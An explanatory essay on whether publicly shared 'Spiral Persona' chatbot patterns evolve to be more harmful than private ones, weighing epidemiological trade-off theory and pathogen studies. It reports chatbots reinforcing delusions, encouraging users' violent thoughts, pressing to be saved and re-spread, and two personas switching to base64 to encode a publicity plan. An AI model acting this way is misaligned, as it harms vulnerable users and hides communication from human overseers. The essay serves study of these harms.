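# Does public sharing select for more harmful self-propagating behavior patterns in chatbots?

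## The claim and the chatbot behavior behind it

Self-propagating patterns are recurring sets of ideas and behaviors in chatbot output that lead people or AI systems to reproduce them elsewhere. The best-known examples appeared in spring 2025, when users of OpenAI's ChatGPT began reporting that their chatbot had "awakened" and publishing its writings, along with prompts for waking others. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026) treated these patterns as parasites. Drawing on the study of disease, Douglas predicted that patterns that get users to post a lot online would end up much more harmful than patterns sustained in a private relationship, meaning a long series of conversations between one user and a chatbot, with no audience.

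People ask this question because some heavy chatbot users have been seriously harmed. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organization for such users, has documented almost 300 cases in which long exchanges with a chatbot left someone highly confident of outlandish beliefs. If how a pattern spreads predicts how much harm it does, developers would know where to focus their efforts. Otherwise, a company could clean up every public post and still miss the worst cases in private chats.

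A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, called the training data, until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. A chatbot is a language model trained further to reply as a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe that assistant as something like a character in a story. In their account, the model learns to simulate many characters from its training data, and the later training brings out and refines one of them. The character a model presents in a conversation is its persona, and a user can push it far from the one the company intended.

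Chatting changes the context, which is the text the model processes before each reply, including the conversation so far. It does not ordinarily change the model itself. A new chat starts without the old conversation, so a persona that developed over weeks is lost unless something restores it. A memory feature can do this by adding material from earlier chats to new ones, and ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on past chats on April 10, 2025. A user can also restore the persona by pasting in a saved description. Training data could bring it back much more slowly, since later models may learn from text that people publish today.

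### Spiral Personas

Douglas built on Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025. Lopez went through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and recorded 115 specific cases. Lopez guessed that the total was somewhere between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The chatbot characters in these cases claimed to be conscious and wrote at length, in a mystical register, about recursion and spirals, so Lopez named them Spiral Personas.

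Almost no cases appeared before January 2025. A few followed, and then the number rose sharply at the start of April. The vast majority began with GPT-4o, although users often moved their personas to other companies' models afterwards. The cause of the April rise is unclear. The notoriously flattering version of GPT-4o that many people blamed came out in late April, too late to explain it. Lopez suspects a March 27 update more than the memory feature, which also arrived slightly late, though users credit memory with helping.

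A typical case starts with a Reddit account, sometimes long dormant, whose owner announces that an AI has awakened. In the few transcripts Lopez could find, the user had often begun with a seed, a short prompt that people share to call up such a persona in another conversation. Lopez tried several seeds on the newer GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. But in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a plainer account from March 2026, Lopez writes that the behavior usually seemed to arise spontaneously.

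The user and the chatbot then begin to post as a pair, which they call a dyad. They start by posting the same introduction on several forums about AI sentience, with a preamble by the human and a long manifesto by the persona. The user gradually stops posting about earlier interests. Soon the chatbot is writing most of the comments, under joint signatures with emoji and titles, and some users eventually stop adding anything of their own. "We are being used as copy and paste bots," one of them remarked on Reddit.

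Many dyads go on to start a project. In September 2025 Lopez called this a very consistent development; the later account for CivAI gives a figure of about 30% of cases, which is still a lot given the work involved. Some dyads write and test new seeds. Others make spores, stored descriptions of one persona that can restore it or move it to another model. Spores are mostly for personal use, though some users spread theirs widely. Other projects include campaigns for AI rights, new subreddits and Discord servers, and manifestos, and many of them are explicitly meant to get into the training data of the next generation of models. In one public exchange two personas switched to base64, a standard encoding that few people can read at sight. Lopez decoded it and found, among other things, a publicity schedule of three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium articles a week.

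Lopez says that psychosis is the exception and that many cases are "rather benign", with no net detriment to the user. The effects range from preventing a suicide to causing one. But Lopez judges most cases to be parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforce false beliefs, and reports trying to write that most were harmless but being unable to say so honestly. The account for CivAI also lists manic states and chatbot addiction as harms.

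These are one observer's impressions of people who posted. They are good evidence that the phenomenon exists and has a recognizable life cycle, but they can't show that posting is associated with harm. Lopez would rarely have learned of users who kept a Spiral Persona private, whether they were happy or miserable.

### What Douglas predicts

Lopez treated the persona as the thing with aims and the language model as the material it runs on. In *Persona Parasitology*, published on February 16, 2026, Douglas argues instead that the replicator, the thing being copied, is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people. Douglas considers this pattern closer to a virus than to a bacterium, and the persona a symptom of it. On this view, a host is whatever carries the pattern, which can be the user, the model's running conversation, or both.

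That shift means a persona's niceness is weak evidence that the pattern behind it is safe. A persona may express a sincere wish for friendship and peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that exhausts its users. It may also express real distress about the end of a chat because personas that do so get saved and reposted.

None of this requires anyone to plan it. Douglas's *Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes behavior guided by predictions about how to reach an outcome from behavior that selection has shaped toward that outcome. Selection here means that some inherited variants leave more copies than others. An earlier post, Douglas's *Selection Pressures on LM Personas* (2025), gives the example of "Nova", a name chatbots often used when they told users that they wanted to go on existing and wanted word of this to spread. The post compares Nova with a hypothetical "Stella", which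 also believes it is conscious but denies it, and asks the user to delete the conversation and never mention it. Stella might be just as common, and we would probably never know. People talk about Nova, so it ends up in training data and in what users expect to find. The example shows selection for talkativeness, but not for harm.

Douglas brings harm into the argument by borrowing the trade-off hypothesis from biology. A parasite can spread more by taking more from its host, up to the point where the host dies or breaks down before passing it on. How much harm a parasite can do and still spread therefore depends on its transmission route, the way it gets from one host to the next. Douglas names four routes for chatbot patterns and matches each to a biological one.

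| Route | How the pattern travels | Biological counterpart | Harm expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing relationship | The same user keeps coming back for weeks or months | Direct contact | Low, tending toward mutual benefit |
| Platform evangelism | The user posts on Reddit, opens Discord servers, shares seeds | A carrier, such as a mosquito | Can be higher; the user must stay well enough to post |
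| Training-data seeding | Published text goes into the training of later models | Contaminated surroundings | Highest tolerated; the user need not stay functional after uploading |
| AI to AI | AI systems pass it to one another | Direct contact between AIs | Unclear; nothing selects against harm to humans |

"Public posting" covers two of these rows, platform evangelism and training-data seeding. A single manifesto on Reddit can do both, by persuading readers now and entering a training set later. Public posting can also overlap with the AI-to-AI route, since the base64 exchange took place in public and AI systems increasingly read what people post. The rows still have to stay separate because the reasoning for each is different.

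In the ongoing relationship, the pattern spreads to new conversations but never reaches a second person. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. One of the 19 asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into conversation after conversation, revising it along the way. This is copying with variation. The user who carries the pattern is also the person it may harm, and if that user stops coming back, the copying ends.

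The table's wording also needs care because its headline prediction is stronger than most of Douglas's argument. The prediction says that public patterns will become much more harmful, but Douglas mostly argues that harm to the user hinders a pattern less when it spreads publicly. Selection would increase harm only if more harmful versions left more copies, and removing a penalty doesn't ensure that. Douglas gives just one direct reason why they might on a platform, which is that a user's psychotic break attracts attention, and concedes in the same passage that a visibly unwell person makes a worse evangelist. A separate argument, that competition for the same users would push patterns toward greater harm, applies only once such patterns are common enough to compete.

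The post's forecasts complicate the claim further. Douglas expects strains that rely on humans for replication to converge on lower harm, and those that don't to find more harmful ways of spreading, but is "particularly unsure" about this. Platform evangelism relies entirely on humans, so the forecast puts it with private relationships and leaves only training-data seeding and AI-to-AI spread on the dangerous side. Three parasitologists read the post before publication and found it broadly sensible as parasitology, which supports the borrowed theory but is not evidence about chatbots. Douglas also makes testable predictions, chiefly that distinct strains specialized by route should be visible by late 2026.

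### Harm to whom

"More harmful" could mean at least three things here, and the disease model speaks to only one of them.

The harm may fall on the user who posts, such as lost sleep, lost friends, delusions or, in the worst cases, death. This corresponds to virulence, the harm an infection does to its host. The basic biological model defines virulence more narrowly, as the extra death rate that the infection causes. The chatbot equivalent would be the rate at which a pattern makes its user stop carrying it. That rate would not include much real damage, such as a false belief held comfortably for years.

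Or the harm may fall on the people who read the posts. Lopez found one dyad spreading seeds with explicit instructions to overwrite the reader's picture of reality. A reader who pastes such a seed into a chatbot becomes a new host, and any harm that follows counts as virulence in the new case. But a pattern that spreads widely can do a lot of damage without becoming more virulent. Suppose one pattern seriously harms one user in a hundred and reaches 10,000 people, while another seriously harms one in ten and reaches 50. The first injures 100 people and the second injures five. Public posting could easily increase the total harm while the typical case gets milder. The total matters for public health, but Douglas's prediction, read as biology, is about the typical case.

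People who neither post nor read can also be hurt. One user in the logs that Moore and colleagues examined came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to be killed. That user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. That fraction can't be applied to chatbot users in general, because the sample was limited to people already known to have been harmed. The researchers also weren't looking for patterns that spread. But the logs show that danger to outsiders can build up in conversations with no audience.

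The trade-off doesn't predict how much a pattern will harm third parties. If a pattern turns its user against a neighbor, the neighbor's injuries don't affect the pattern's spread unless they somehow interrupt it, for instance because the police arrive. The same applies to harm to humans in general once AI systems do the transmitting, since people are then third parties. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with AI agents (language models that act on their own using tools), defines such an idea by its power to spread and calls any other change in behavior its "content", which may be benign or harmful.

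### What has to be true

For public posting to select for greater harm to users, three things must hold.

*Patterns are inherited with variation.* A new case has to resemble the case it came from more than it resembles other Spiral Personas, and the copies have to differ in ways that affect how well they spread. Commenters on Lopez's post doubted the resemblance. A seed may carry very little information and only trigger behavior the model was already disposed to produce, much as a misfolded prion protein causes neighboring proteins to misfold. In that case, public and private personas might still differ in harm because different people use them or because a company changed its model, but not because of selection between patterns.

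*Harming the user hinders a private pattern more than a public one.* The argument is clearest for severe harm, since a user in the hospital stops chatting but a seed already on Reddit stays there. Less severe harm may not end the relationship. Someone who has drifted away from friends and family has more time for the chatbot, and Douglas names this as one bad path for private patterns, in which they get as much devotion as possible without quite making the user unable to live an ordinary life.

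*Harm, or something tied to it, helps a pattern spread in public.* Without this premise, the other two would still leave public patterns more harmful than private ones, but only because the private ones would grow milder while the public ones stayed the same. Posting would not have made anything worse. The damage itself need not be what attracts readers. Grand claims and a sense of mission may attract them and also do serious harm to the person who makes the claims, so selection for the claims would also select for the harm.

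## How the virulence–transmission trade-off works

For most of the twentieth century, biologists expected parasites to eventually become harmless. A strain that kills its host cuts short its own spread, so milder strains should gradually replace it. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, connect this "avirulence hypothesis" with the pathologist Theobald Smith. Smith's own theory was more complex than the usual version of it, according to *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases*.

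*Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* recounts objections that critics raised from the 1940s onward. The main gap in the older argument is the effect of mildness on transmission. A parasite usually has to multiply inside its host before it can reach another, and it uses up the host's resources to do so. A strain that does no damage may therefore hardly spread.

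In 1982 Anderson and May built this objection into a mathematical model. They showed that if more harmful strains also spread faster, or resist the immune system for longer, the most successful strain may do a moderate amount of harm. A year later Paul Ewald, in *Host-Parasite Relations, Vectors, and the Evolution of Disease Severity*, used similar reasoning to explain why insect-borne diseases can be so severe. A mosquito can bite someone too ill to get out of bed, so severe illness does less to stop the disease from spreading. Douglas's comparison of platform evangelism with mosquito-borne disease comes from this argument.

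### The reproduction number

The model scores each strain by its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, start from the standard formula:

R0 = βS / (μ + ν + γ)

- β (beta) is the transmission rate. It combines how often an infected host meets a susceptible one with the chance that a meeting passes on the infection.
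- S is the density of susceptible hosts, meaning those who could still catch the disease.
- μ (mu) is the background death rate, from all other causes.
- ν (nu) is virulence, in the narrow sense of an extra death rate.
- γ (gamma) is the recovery rate, at which hosts clear the infection.

The top of the fraction, βS, is the number of new infections that one infected host causes per day. The bottom is the sum of the rates of the three ways an infection can end, and one divided by that sum is the average length of an infection. If a host infects 0.5 people a day and the three rates add up to 0.1 per day, then on average the infection lasts ten days and causes five new cases.

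A strain with a higher R0 replaces a strain with a lower one, provided the number of cases is steady. Pugliese explains why in *Evolutionary dynamics of virulence*. In a steady state, each case causes one new case on average, since otherwise the number of cases would still be changing. The resident strain therefore leaves just enough susceptible hosts for each of its cases to cause one more. With the same supply of hosts, each case of a new strain with a higher R0 causes more than one. The new strain spreads and reduces the supply further, so each case of the resident strain causes fewer than one new case, and that strain dies out.

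### The shape of the curve

If virulence (ν) affected nothing else in the formula, raising it would only increase the denominator. The best value would then be zero, and the older view would be right. The trade-off hypothesis makes β depend on ν, so that a strain can spread faster only by doing more harm. The outcome then depends on how much extra spread each increase in harm brings.

If transmission rises with harm in a straight line from zero, doubling the harm doubles the transmission rate. It also shortens the infection, but by less than half, because background death and recovery also end infections. R0 therefore keeps rising, and selection favors as much harm as possible. But if the line starts well above zero, so that a harmless version already spreads well, and extra harm adds little transmission, the harmless version has the highest R0.

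When the trade-off curve accelerates, so that each extra bit of harm brings more spread than the last, the outcome can depend on how harmful a strain is at the start. Pugliese finds that there is often a threshold, and that strains starting below it evolve toward harmlessness while those starting above it become more harmful without limit.

Most models assume a saturating curve, in which transmission rises with virulence but levels off, as Ben‐Ami (2017) notes in *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*. If nearly every contact already passes on the infection, a heavier infection can't add much. Extra harm therefore increases spread a lot at first and almost not at all later, but it keeps shortening the infection, so R0 can peak at an intermediate level of harm. *Prevalence and the rate of antigenic evolution are jointly determined* (2026) gives the condition as β″(ν)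 < 0, which means that the slope of the curve keeps falling. Pugliese points out that even under this condition, R0 may peak at zero harm.

For a chatbot pattern, the curve would plot new users or conversations per day against the rate at which the pattern makes users drop out. Douglas's table ranks the routes by expected harm but doesn't specify this curve. The general idea of a trade-off is compatible with selection favoring moderate harm, ever-increasing harm or no harm at all.

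### A worked example

A simple saturating curve is β = bν/(k + ν). Here b is the highest transmission rate a strain can approach, and k is the virulence at which it reaches half of that. Let d = μ + γ, the rate at which infections would end if they did no harm. Then

R0 = bSν / [(k + ν)(d + ν)]

Setting the derivative with respect to ν to zero gives ν² = kd, so the virulence with the highest R0 is

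ν* = √(kd)

The table takes k = 0.04 per day and compares a long-lasting infection with a short one.

| | Long infection (d = 0.01 per day) | Short infection (d = 0.25 per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length if harmless | 100 days | 4 days |
| Best virulence, ν* | 0.02 per day | 0.10 per day |
| Average length at that virulence | 33 days | 2.9 days |
| Share of cases that die of the infection | 67% | 29% |

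Infections that would end soon anyway favor more harmful strains. A parasite that kills its host loses whatever time the infection had left, which isn't much in a short infection. If bS is 1 per day, a strain with virulence 0.02 causes about 11 new cases in the long infection, against 6.5 for a strain with virulence 0.10. In the short infection, the more virulent strain causes more new cases, 2.0 against 1.2.

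The effect doesn't depend on this particular curve. Frank's 1996 review, *Models of Parasite Virulence*, uses β = bνˢ, which has diminishing returns when s is below 1. The best virulence is then sd/(1 − s), which rises in proportion to d.

It also matters little what ends the infections, as long as it ends mild and severe cases at the same rate. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* treats the periodic clearing of chicken sheds as an added death rate. If a tenth of infections survive each clearing and the sheds are cleared every 40 days, the added rate is about 0.06 per day. A company could have a similar effect on chatbot patterns by retiring a model or wiping its stored memories, which would end many cases regardless of how harmful they were.

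This result about duration is the strongest theoretical support for Douglas's prediction. If public patterns tend to lose users quickly for reasons unrelated to harm, such as boredom, selection could make them more virulent than patterns in long private relationships. But publicity itself doesn't change the optimum. Neither b nor S appears in √(kd), so a bigger audience raises the R0 of mild and harsh strains in the same proportion. A private relationship that would have ended within days even without harm favors harm as much as a public one that would have ended equally soon.

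The last row of the table shows why the share of cases that end in death can be a misleading test of the prediction. Virulence is five times higher in the short infection, yet a much smaller share of cases ends in death, because most end first for other reasons. Kennedy (2023), in *Death is overrated*, gives this share as ν/(ν + γ + μ). With the saturating curve used here, the share at the best virulence always falls as d rises. Cressler and colleagues also warn that common measures such as deaths per case can move in the opposite direction to the death rate used in the theory. A survey that counted the fraction of users who eventually came to harm could therefore find public patterns milder even if Douglas were right about virulence, so it would also need to record how long each user was exposed.

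### What the model assumes

Kun and colleagues list ten assumptions behind these results and give exceptions to them. One assumption is that the pathogen spreads by contact between hosts, without carriers or contaminated surroundings. This excludes the biological counterparts of both kinds of public posting in Douglas's table, so the basic formula can't simply be applied to such posting.

The model also assumes that harm is a by-product of whatever helps the pathogen spread, usually its growth inside the host. Ebert and Bull (2008), in *The evolution and expression of virulence*, contrast this with symptoms that directly help transmission, such as severe diarrhea, which may carry large numbers of bacteria to new hosts. If a psychotic break attracts attention, as Douglas suggests, that harm would also directly help the behavior pattern spread, whereas the damage that comes with attractive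 grand claims would be a by-product.

A trait can improve spread without increasing harm. A pathogen that has only recently reached humans is probably badly adapted to spreading among them. Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021) explain in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* that it may therefore have "no-cost" improvements available, such as a mutation that helps it pass from person to person without making anyone sicker. The trade-off starts to apply only once these easy improvements have run out. Chatbot patterns are very new, so the same could easily be true of them. A catchier name or a shorter seed might help a pattern spread without doing the user any more harm.

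New infections can also be severe without any selection for severity. Ebert and Bull's example is botulinum toxin, which did not evolve to kill people. Similarly, a pattern could be dangerous from its first appearance because of how a company trained its model.

Another assumption is that harm ends transmission, which is not true of some pathogens. Ebola can spread from corpses, and the bacterium that Ben‐Ami studied in water fleas releases its spores only after it has killed the host. Killing too early is still a disadvantage for that bacterium, because it leaves few spores or none, but this disadvantage is different from the one in the formula. In other diseases, the damage comes after the infectious period, so it doesn't limit spread.

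Host deaths also select only weakly against virulence in mild infections. Kennedy imagines a cold-like virus that lasts five days, infects one person a day and kills almost nobody. Selection would still favor a mutation that raised transmission from 1.00 to 1.01 people a day, even if it also raised the fatality rate to about 1%. That increase in fatality is larger than the difference between a common cold and COVID-19, yet no known cold virus has made such a jump.

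Kennedy suggests that people's reactions often hold such viruses back. Sick people stay at home, and others avoid them. In the formula, this multiplies R0 by (1 − fD), where D is the share of infections that someone detects and f is the fraction by which detection reduces their spread. If people detect half of all infections and those hosts then cut their contacts by 40%, R0 falls by 20%, as much as it would if the virus killed one host in five.

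Most chatbot users who come to harm don't die either, so users quitting or other people stepping in would have to be the main limits on their patterns. Posting could make others more likely to step in, since friends and moderators can see the posts. In that respect, a private pattern might face less resistance than a public one, the reverse of what Douglas expects.

The worked example also treats recovery as fixed. More virulent strains may be harder to clear, because a fast-growing parasite can outpace the immune system. In Frank's model of this second trade-off, virulence benefits the parasite by prolonging the infection, even though it doesn't increase daily transmission. In that model, the optimal virulence doesn't depend on the background death rate or the number of susceptible hosts. The isolation that Douglas fears in private relationships might work in a similar way, by making a chatbot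 pattern harder to give up. Selection could then favor some harm even without public sharing.

### When strains share a host

So far we have considered hosts that carry only one strain. When several strains share a host, a strain gains less from restraint. By exploiting the host slowly, it keeps the host alive longer, but a strain that exploits the host faster also benefits from the extra time and takes more of the host's resources.

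Frank shows this with a deliberately simple model, in which a strain's success is its share of the host's output multiplied by the time the host survives. Virulence evolves to 1 − r, where r is relatedness, a measure of how alike the parasites in one host are. A virulence of 1 would leave no time for transmission. With a single strain, r is 1 and virulence falls close to zero, because the only benefit of exploiting the host in this model is a bigger share. With n unrelated strains, r is 1/n, so two strains give a virulence of one half and four give three quarters.

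The same competition can leave the earlier model with no optimal virulence. If transmission rises with the square root of virulence, Frank's version of the R0 formula gives an optimal virulence of d for a single strain. The optimum rises to 2d at a relatedness of three quarters, and at one half virulence has no upper limit.

*Super- and Coinfection* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2002) models two forms of competition between strains in the same host. In superinfection, the more virulent strain quickly drives out its rival, while in coinfection both remain and go on infecting other hosts. Both models predict considerably more virulence than the strain with the highest R0 would have. But Frank points out that this extra virulence disappears if all the strains in a host gain equally from the damage, because a more harmful strain then has no advantage over the others.

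Superinfection can reverse the duration result. When hosts die sooner from other causes, fewer are infected at once, so strains have fewer chances to take over each other's hosts. Cressler and colleagues report that virulence can then fall as background mortality rises. The best theoretical argument for Douglas's prediction therefore works only if patterns seldom displace one another. That condition conflicts with Douglas's separate argument from competition, which requires patterns common enough to compete for the same users.

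Selection inside a single host can also favor a mutant that grows faster than its neighbors, takes over the host, and kills it before spreading to anyone else. Frank discusses bacterial meningitis as a possible case. The trade-off model describes the average strain in a population, so it allows for rare cases like this. Something similar might happen when one user keeps revising a saved persona, as one person did in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. The version that most completely absorbed that user could prevail, even if it never reached anyone else.

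### The growth phase of an epidemic

R0 is the number of new cases an infection causes, regardless of how quickly it causes them. Speed makes no difference in a steady population, but it can during an epidemic, as an example from Frank shows. One strain causes two new infections a day and lasts one day on average, so its R0 is 2. Another causes one a day and lasts five days on average, so its R0 is 5. The first strain's cases grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 per day, and the second's at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If both start from equal numbers and grow unchecked for ten days, the strain with the lower R0 ends up about seven times as common as the other.

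In this phase, selection favors the highest growth rate, βS − (μ + ν + γ). For the saturating curve in the worked example, the virulence that maximizes growth is √(bSk) − k. With k still at 0.04 and bS at 1 per day, this optimum is 0.16, well above both values in the table. If bS rises to 4, because there are more susceptible hosts or they are easier to reach, the optimum rises to 0.36. It now depends on the size of the audience and no longer on the background rate d.

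Publicity could therefore favor more harmful patterns for a while. As an epidemic spreads, the number of susceptible hosts (S) falls, and selection begins to favor the strains with the highest R0. Ebert and Bull say that people often misunderstand the trade-off model and think that opportunities for transmission keep raising virulence after that point. In a steady state, extra opportunities only increase the number of infected hosts, until each case again causes one new case on average.

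The rise in Spiral Personas in April 2025 might have been a growth phase of this kind, if people were mostly catching the pattern from one another and not just reacting to a change in ChatGPT. But Visher and colleagues explain that chance can easily outweigh selection at the very start of an outbreak, when cases are few. An early variant might become common simply because the person who posted it had a lot of followers.

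## What pathogens show about the trade-off

Biologists can test the trade-off hypothesis by checking whether more harmful strains spread faster, whether their infections end sooner, and whether moderately harmful strains cause the most new cases. Few studies check all three. The best supporting evidence comes from a rabbit virus, HIV and a bacterium that infects house finches.

### Three supporting cases

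Myxoma virus comes from a South American rabbit called the tapeti, in which it causes a harmless skin tumor. Mosquitoes and fleas pick it up on their mouthparts and carry it to the next animal. It is lethal in European rabbits, and in 1950 scientists tested it in Australia as a way to control wild rabbits. The virus seemed to die out at the five test sites, then reappeared that December and spread over much of southeastern Australia (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015, *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*). Rabbit numbers fell by over 90%, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*.

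The original strain of myxoma virus killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. Over the following decades, the virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues collected virus from the field and tested it on laboratory rabbits, which had not evolved resistance. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that strains that killed 90–99% had taken over within two years, even though people kept releasing more virulent ones. Most of the weakened strains killed 70–95%, according to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that virulence then stayed fairly stable for most of the period up to 1981, with most samples in the middle grades of Fenner's scale.

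Kerr and colleagues attribute the success of these strains to how long infections lasted. A rabbit with a slightly weakened strain lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. Strongly weakened strains did worse because the rabbit's immune system could control them. The original evidence linked harm with the duration of infection. According to Wargo, Kurath and colleagues (2021), in *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs*, researchers later added a link between harm and transmission rate, which fitted the field data better.

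The same thing happened in Europe after a separate strain was released in France, so the Australian result was probably not a fluke. But the "moderate" strains that came to dominate still killed most of their hosts. The virus also spread less when it killed quickly, even though mosquitoes carried it.

For HIV, researchers measure harm by the set-point viral load, the fairly steady amount of virus in the blood during the years before AIDS. It varies up to 1,000-fold between patients. In *Variation in HIV-1 set-point viral load*, Fraser, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2007) estimated how long the stage before AIDS lasts from 123 men in Amsterdam, using only data from before effective treatment. They estimated the transmission rate from couples in Zambia in which only one partner had the virus. The last column of the table shows the product of the two estimates.

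| Viral load (copies per milliliter) | Years before AIDS | Transmissions per year | Transmissions over the whole stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.6 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 0.31 | 0.7 |

The transmission rate levels off while the duration keeps falling, so the total peaks in the middle, as the saturating curve predicts. Fraser and colleagues measured both links, though in different populations, and calculated from them that the peak is at about 33,000 copies. The calculation assumes that people change partners often enough that the rate of partner change doesn't limit the spread. The average was about 23,000 copies in the Dutch cohort and 55,000 in the Zambian one.

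The match between the calculated peak and real patients could be a coincidence. Selection could have produced it only if people tend to inherit their viral load from whoever infected them, and Fraser and colleagues left that question open. Later work suggests that viral load is partly inherited in this way. *HIV-1 Transmitting Couples Have Similar Viral Load Set-Points in Rakai, Uganda* found that viral loads were similar within couples in which one partner had infected the other. Using European data, Blanquart, Wymant and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Viral genetic variation accounts for a third of variability in HIV-1* that genetic differences in the virus explain a third of the variation in viral load.

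Blanquart, Grabowski and colleagues, in *A transmission-virulence evolutionary trade-off explains attenuation of HIV-1 in Uganda*, then measured both links in a single Ugandan cohort. They calculated a much lower optimum, about 2,500 copies, and predicted that the virus would become milder. Viral loads in new cases did fall by about 60% between 1995 and 2012, and none of the other explanations they checked could account for the drop. This is better evidence than the earlier match because the model predicted the direction of change. But viral loads rose in North America and Europe over recent decades, and the two calculated optima differ by a factor of about 13, so even for one virus, an optimum from one population may not apply to another.

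Bonneaud, Tardy and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen*, looked for the peak in *Mycoplasma gallisepticum*, a bacterium that gives house finches severe conjunctivitis. They gave 55 isolates, samples taken from different sick birds over 20 years, to finches from Arizona, where the disease had never occurred. Each of these birds shared a cage with one healthy bird for about five weeks. The analysis covered the 46 isolates that established an infection.

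The researchers measured harm as the average swelling around the eyes in photographs. They counted a bird as dead once it stopped trying to avoid a person's hand, since a wild finch that sick would probably starve or be killed by a predator. The experiment measured the link between harm and transmission rate directly, and isolates that caused more swelling reached the healthy bird sooner. When the researchers multiplied transmission rate by the length of the infection, the result was highest for isolates that caused intermediate swelling, as predicted.

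It didn't find the usual mechanism, growth inside the host, since bacterial numbers didn't predict how fast a finch infected its neighbor. Finches spread the disease through eye secretions, so the eye symptoms themselves seem to matter more than bacterial numbers. A trade-off can evidently arise even when the harm directly helps the pathogen spread, as Douglas suggests a psychotic break might help a chatbot pattern spread.

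The researchers tested nearly every isolate in only one bird, so differences between birds add a lot of noise. They also had to assume how long the milder infections would have lasted, though the peak remained when they changed the assumption from 35 days to 83. The healthy finches couldn't avoid their sick cage-mates, whereas wild finches might.

### How general the links are

Visher and colleagues list seven combinations of host and pathogen, including these three, in which studies support a peak at intermediate harm. Because the list includes only successes, it can't show how often the hypothesis fails. Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019), in *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, went through more than 6,000 papers on animal diseases and found only 29 with usable data on at least one of the hypothesis's four basic links. Their strict analysis included only pathogens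 that spread by contact and measures that match the theory. A broader analysis also included insect-borne diseases and substitutes for the death rate, such as weight loss.

| Link | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth inside the host, more harm | 8 strict, 14 broad | Clear increase |
| Faster growth inside the host, faster transmission | 4 strict, 10 broad | Clear increase |
| More harm, faster transmission | 0 strict, 9 broad | No detectable relationship |
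| More harm, slower recovery | 1 | Too little data to analyze |

The third row shows the trade-off itself, the relationship between harm and transmission. The estimated slope was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.29, on a scale where 1 would mean that harm and transmission rise by the same number of standard deviations. That is compatible with a fairly strong positive relationship, a fairly strong negative one or none. The first two rows don't settle the matter, because harm and transmission can be unrelated even if growth explains part of the variation in each, as long as it explains only part.

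Acevedo and colleagues also couldn't establish that any of the curves level off, which must happen for the theory to predict a peak at moderate harm. The estimates were too uncertain, and none was statistically significant. Even the first row is somewhat fragile, because the strict result loses significance if one study of monarch butterflies is removed. The only study of recovery that met their criteria was Anderson and May's original analysis of myxoma.

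These links also come from comparing strains of one pathogen, and comparing different pathogens can give the opposite result. Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues (2017), in *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens*, found that among 61 species, the slower-growing ones tended to be more virulent. Douglas likens training-data seeding to the spread of parasites through contaminated surroundings. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of such parasites and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission.

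### Harm that the trade-off doesn't explain

Pathogens can become more harmful without selection for harm. For *Virulence and Pathogen Multiplication* (2011), Chapuis, Pagès and colleagues grew 80 lines of *Xenorhabdus nematophila*, a bacterium that kills insects, in an artificial medium, moving each line to fresh medium daily, 40 times in all. The bacteria had no contact with insects, yet they became deadlier to insects than their ancestor. They also started growing sooner, but this doesn't seem to explain the increase, because the deadliest lines started no sooner than the others and in some comparisons started last. Adapting to one environment had changed the harm the bacteria did in another. Similarly, a chatbot pattern that adapts to the tastes of Reddit readers might become more or less harmful in private conversations without any selection on that harm.

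In other diseases, most of the harm comes too late to limit the spread. Wargo and colleagues measured how much of a rainbow trout virus each fish released into the water over about a month. Release peaked on the second or third day, while deaths began around the fifth. The fish released 10 to 1,000 times as much virus in the first few days as in all the time after, so their deaths barely reduced the total. Fish also took longer to recover from the deadlier strains, so they released virus for longer. These strains had the overall advantage, and the researchers found no apparent limit on how deadly the virus could become.

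But the milder strains gained the advantage when the researchers added culling to a mathematical model based on their data. Fish farms often kill every fish in a pond or tank once deaths reach a certain level, which also removes infected fish that are still releasing virus. A chatbot user who posts dozens of seeds in the first month and breaks down in the sixth would resemble an infected trout on a farm that doesn't cull. The breakdown would limit the pattern's public spread only if somebody responded by removing the posts or stopping other users who were still spreading it.

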